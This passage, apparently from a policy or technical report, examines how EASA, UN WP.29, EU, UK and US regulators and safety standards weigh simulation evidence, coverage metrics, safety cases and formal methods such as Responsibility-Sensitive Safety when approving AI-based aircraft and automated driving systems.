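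EASA's consultation closed on 10 March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of 10 September, EASA had not published its responses to the comments or issued the second proposal planned for 2026. The second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Until it does, nothing directly connects the specifications to the rules for approving a particular aircraft.

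EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from stored knowledge and logic) and advanced automation, in which the person responsible may be at a remote site or absent.

Reinforcement learning makes the simulator much more important. Issue 02 tells developers to divide their data into separate sets for training, validation and testing. A controller that learns by trial and error generates its own data by acting in an environment, which for aircraft is usually simulated. If the simulator makes the rudder too effective in a crosswind, the controller can learn to depend on the extra force. It will then pass any number of separate test scenarios in the same simulator but may drift off a real runway. A comparison with flight data could expose the error.

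mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters of Issue 03, indicates how EASA might handle this. Developers would have to justify the correctness, completeness and representativeness of their scenarios, as they do for training data. EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system, so it aims to limit the conditions of use and manage the remaining uncertainty.

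According to mefby, the draft would also let a system that makes operations safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except for the most catastrophic failure conditions. A developer would need to show the improvement, and one plausible way is a large simulated comparison like those between ACAS X and TCAS. Such a comparison depends on the assumed encounters, so an error in the encounter model could lead to weaker scrutiny of the software.

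The draft also allows "shadow operations", in which the system runs during real flights to gather data. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would collect 300,000 hours annually, enough to support a rate of one serious error per 100,000 hours if the system made none. The same fleet would need 10,000 years to support the one-in-a-billion target. If the system has no control of the aircraft during these flights, they test what it perceives and recommends, but not how the flight would have gone had it acted. The developer still needs a simulator or a flight test to find that out.

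## How road vehicle regulators and safety assessors weigh simulation

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. Both count simulation as one of three kinds of test evidence, alongside track tests and driving on public roads. The manufacturer presents this evidence in a safety case, so the weight of a simulated result depends largely on who reviews the case and what they ask about the simulator.

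### The UN rules

Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers don't need approval before selling a car. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement should start putting the rules into national law or explain in writing why it can't.

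Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's members on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that entry into force would take about a month.

Under both texts, the system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer argues that it does in a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a type approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, while the global regulation also allows a designated assessor to review it, depending on the country. According to UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), Japan's co-chair told WP.29 that the drafts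 rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict test methods with pass marks.

*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells coverage software, quotes the rules on coverage. Manufacturers must choose scenarios that give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and explain the metrics and targets they used to decide what is reasonable. The quoted paragraphs set no minimum figure. One manufacturer could divide cut-in speeds into 12 intervals and another into 120, and both could report 95% coverage, so the authority has to judge the metric as well as the score.

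An annex allows manufacturers to measure coverage both by the scenarios they feed into a test and by the behaviour the vehicle shows. If a simulated cut-in fails to trigger, the run counts towards the first measure but not the second.

Assessors also check whether "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" is sufficient. Road testing is one of the pillars, so Foretellix goes too far in interpreting the rules as meaning that "miles driven is not evidence". Combined coverage can hide how much depends on the simulator. If simulation covers 95% of the listed conditions and track tests cover 5%, the total may look nearly complete even though at least 90% of the conditions have had no physical test.

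### Credible simulators and confirmatory tests

Manufacturers must therefore show that their virtual tools are credible. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and suppliers in the United States, the draft global regulation covered this in great detail, down to the qualifications of individuals who work on the simulation tools. The Alliance wanted assessors to focus on the simulator's outputs instead. It also objected that the draft set no benchmark for "sufficient" validation.

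The lack of a benchmark for acceptable simulator error is the more serious problem. In the track experiment with the Apollo driving software, the simulator overstated the smallest distance to the pedestrian by up to 3.91 metres, and one authority could accept that error while another rejected it. The objection to checking qualifications is reasonable where track measurements exist. They usually don't exist for a high-speed crash in heavy rain, so an assessor has to rely more on how the simulator was built and who built it, although qualified people can also build a wrong model.

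Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) would let assessors choose scenarios based on the system description and the claims in the safety case. The tests could fall inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and could be virtual if they stay within the simulation tools' capabilities.

A few confirmatory tests are unlikely to find rare failures. If a car fails in 1% of the relevant scenarios, 20 randomly chosen tests have only an 18% chance of finding a failure. Assessors are more likely to find failures if they pick cases close to known ones, which is how the Apollo testers found a near miss that the simulator had scored as comfortably safe. Confirmatory tests on the manufacturer's own simulator can show that the reported results are genuine, but they repeat any error in the simulator.

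Some of the assessment rules are still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises UN vehicle documents, describes a British paper from September that lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. WP.29 may adopt a guidance document in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The guidance should make authorities' decisions more consistent.

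The rules are meant to be technology-neutral, so they apply equally to a neural network and a hand-written program. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 Japan proposed considering specific requirements for end-to-end systems. Japan was concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a system reaches a decision, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. The working group responsible for amendments has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

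### The EU's scenarios and safety target

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It lists scenarios, such as changing lane or turning at a junction, that a manufacturer must consider if they can occur in the vehicle's operational design domain. The manufacturer must also use both expert knowledge and recorded data to derive scenarios for situations the list leaves out. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research body, devotes an appendix of its guidance to generating scenarios and measuring their coverage.

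The tests must include parameter values beyond those already recorded. For example, if the smallest gap in a manufacturer's recorded cut-ins is 8 metres, the tests have to include smaller gaps. This helps correct a catalogue built only from recordings, but the manufacturer still has to decide how far below 8 metres to go.

The 2022 text also gives an indicative safety target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer can justify a different measure. The target is stricter than the American road death rate of 2013, which works out at about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours at 25 miles per hour.

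By the $3/n$ rule, showing that a system meets the target takes

$$n \approx \frac{3}{10^{-7}} = 30 \text{ million hours}$$

without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. No manufacturer could drive that far before its first approval. It has to estimate the death rate indirectly, for example from simulated crashes and a model of the injuries they cause, and the result then depends on the assumed traffic distribution.

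Under the EU rules, the assessment of a virtual tool covers five things: what the simulator can represent, how closely its results match physical measurements, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the ODD. A simulator that matches braking tests perfectly could still fail the last check if the ODD includes rain and its camera model can't represent rain.

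The consolidated version of March 2026 includes an amendment on automated parking. Parking is one of the easier uses to support with simulation because cars move slowly enough for testers to repeat nearly any simulated collision at the same speed with a soft dummy. They can therefore check the simulator's accuracy in the collisions themselves.

### Local evidence in the United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard similar to the one in the UN rules, based on careful and competent human drivers. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposed separating approval of a vehicle type from approval to deploy it in a particular place. It argued that tests in two places can't justify approval in a third, untested place.

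Simulation could narrow that gap. A developer can scan the third town and test the car in a virtual copy before it drives there. The copy would reproduce the roads, but the behaviour of local drivers and pedestrians would have to come from recordings made in the town.

### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, a manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards. The table compares who reviews the evidence.

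| Rules | Review before deployment | Safety level |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Type approval authority | A competent and careful human driver |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Approval authority or designated assessor, depending on the country | The same |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Type approval authority | Criteria set by the manufacturer, with one death per 10 million hours as a guide |
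| US federal standards | None by the government, unless the vehicle needs an exemption | Compliance with the standards and no unreasonable risk |

The United States voted for the global regulation in June, but the vote doesn't make it American law. NHTSA had already started work in March on its own performance requirements for automated driving. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) notes that any federal standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, with test procedures that let a manufacturer check that its vehicle complies.

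Objective tests work better for brakes than for learned controllers. If the government publishes every speed and distance in advance, a manufacturer can train its network on exactly those scenarios. Publishing only ranges and drawing the test values at random would make this harder. A simulated test would also have to give the same result each time it is repeated, which rules out flaky tests.

NHTSA reviews some vehicles in advance. A car that doesn't meet every standard, perhaps because it has no steering wheel, needs an exemption. Under a process introduced in 2025, the agency can first authorise a limited service and widen it as the system develops. Each step could give NHTSA road data to compare with the manufacturer's predictions from simulation, if the agency asked for those predictions.

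The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, which dates from 2017, and will issue the new version in chapters, according to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and "Verification and Validation with Advanced Testing Methodologies" among the planned topics. The comment period runs until July 2027, so American manufacturers are unlikely to have final federal advice on simulation before then.

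### Measurable criteria and independent review

NHTSA asked for comments on the draft global regulation in January 2026. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation agreed that "competent and careful human driver" is too vague to measure. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to clarify how anyone would test equivalence with such a driver if the agency used this standard. The Alliance preferred to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk until research produces a usable benchmark.

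The Japanese framework's benchmark is a careful driver defined by a reaction delay and a braking curve, which are enough to calculate which cut-ins are avoidable. No similar formula covers situations such as a construction worker holding a stop sign. A proposal for the UN guidance document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, calls the careful driver a "general concept" and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, so two manufacturers could compare their simulated results against quite different drivers.

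Consumer Reports warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and called for independent assessment by NHTSA or outside experts. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) went further and asked for pre-approval, third-party review and public summaries of safety cases.

The Alliance replied that NHTSA has no legal authority to approve vehicles in advance and that no country has the technical capacity for reviews as deep as the draft envisaged. It would accept audits of documents, and reviewers employed by the manufacturer if they were suitably separate from the development team. The lack of capacity is a real obstacle, but it is also a reason to be cautious about safety cases that nobody outside the company has examined. Waymo's fix for vehicles that drove past stopped school buses apparently passed the company's own checks, and an outside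 reviewer might have asked for the missing test.

The Alliance also objected to the draft's requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". A good falsification program will probably find some simulated collision that the car causes, however unlikely, and under an absolute rule that single run could count as evidence of a violation. The manufacturer that searches hardest would then have the worst record. A rule based on unreasonable risk would let the manufacturer argue that the failure is too improbable to make the car unacceptably dangerous.

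The Alliance also fears that courts could treat internal safety analyses as admissions, and it asked for legal protection. Such protection would give developers one less reason to avoid looking for failures. But broad secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to learn which failures a company knew about, so any protection would need to preserve regulators' access.

Consumer Reports also asked for better data after deployment. NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025, but it can't calculate a crash rate without the miles driven. With both figures, the agency could check a manufacturer's simulated crash rate against the actual rate on the road.

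### How assessors question a simulated result

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, helps assessors judge a safety case. It gives long lists of hazards, methods and common mistakes that the safety case has to address, and it requires an assessment by someone independent of the developers. It doesn't set a pass mark for crashes or prescribe a road test. In a 2020 notice, NHTSA classed it as a measure of the development process rather than of the vehicle's performance.

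ISO/TS 5083 is an international technical specification that gives guidance on design, testing and monitoring after release for systems that do all the driving under limited conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) gives its publication date as 31 May 2025. It does not apply to systems that were already in use or development by then.

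Suppose a developer reports 100,000 random simulated cut-ins without a collision and claims that the collision probability is below 0.003% per cut-in. The arithmetic follows the $3/n$ rule. An assessor could still ask:

1. **Does the claim concern real cut-ins?** If so, the developer needs track or road data showing that the simulator is accurate at the speeds and in the weather covered by the claim.
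2. **Where did the distribution of cut-ins come from?** Recordings made on dry roads don't support a claim about rain.
3. **Did the developer choose the software version before running the test?** Otherwise the bound may be invalid.
4. **What would reveal a wrong assumption after release?** The developer could count real cut-ins with very small gaps. If the model predicts one gap below 5 metres in 10,000 cut-ins and the fleet records 30, the distribution is wrong.

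The measurements in the fourth question are called safety performance indicators. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested some of them on SHRP2, the American driving study. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Most alarms could still be false, because normal driving is far more common than crashes.

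Assessors mostly agree that simulation cannot stand alone. MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024) describes it as a supplement to physical testing, useful for tests that would be too dangerous on a road. According to guidance from the University of York, some tests with a real vehicle will always be necessary, because simulation can show that a car copes with known triggers of failure but is less suited to arguing that it will cope with unknown ones. Road tests have a similar limit when a trigger is rare.

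### Formal proof and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

None of these rules or standards requires formal proof for approval. The UN's three pillars are all forms of testing. A manufacturer can still include a proof in its safety case, because the evidence for a claim doesn't have to come from a test. ISO 26262, an older standard for failures in vehicle electronics, recommends formal verification as one technique for critical software units, but it was written for conventional programs.

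The best-known candidate for such a proof is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules that Corso and colleagues used to assign blame for simulated crashes. Researchers at the company Mobileye published them in 2017. One formula gives the smallest safe distance behind another car:

$$d = v_r t + \frac{1}{2} a t^2 + \frac{(v_r + a t)^2}{2 b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_f}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $t$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it responds and then brakes at only $b_r$, while the front car brakes as hard as $b_f$. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

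In the motorway cut-in used earlier, the rear car drives at 100 km/h and the front car at 80 km/h. If the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² while responding and then brakes at 6 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 52 metres. The cut-in left a gap of 11 metres, so under RSS the other driver created the danger. The automated car must then brake to restore a safe distance.

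A mathematical proof shows that road users won't collide if they all follow the rules and the assumptions about braking and response times hold. RSS could also supply one of the measurable criteria that Consumer Reports and the Alliance want, since a simulator can compare the actual gap with the formula's safe distance at every time step. But someone has to choose the braking and response-time values. Assuming that the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², for example, reduces the safe distance from 52 to 42 metres, so some runs that failed before would pass.

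The proof also assumes that the automated car locates the other vehicles accurately. If its neural network places the car ahead 20 metres too far away, the driving software could keep a measured gap of exactly the distance RSS requires while the real gap is 20 metres too short.
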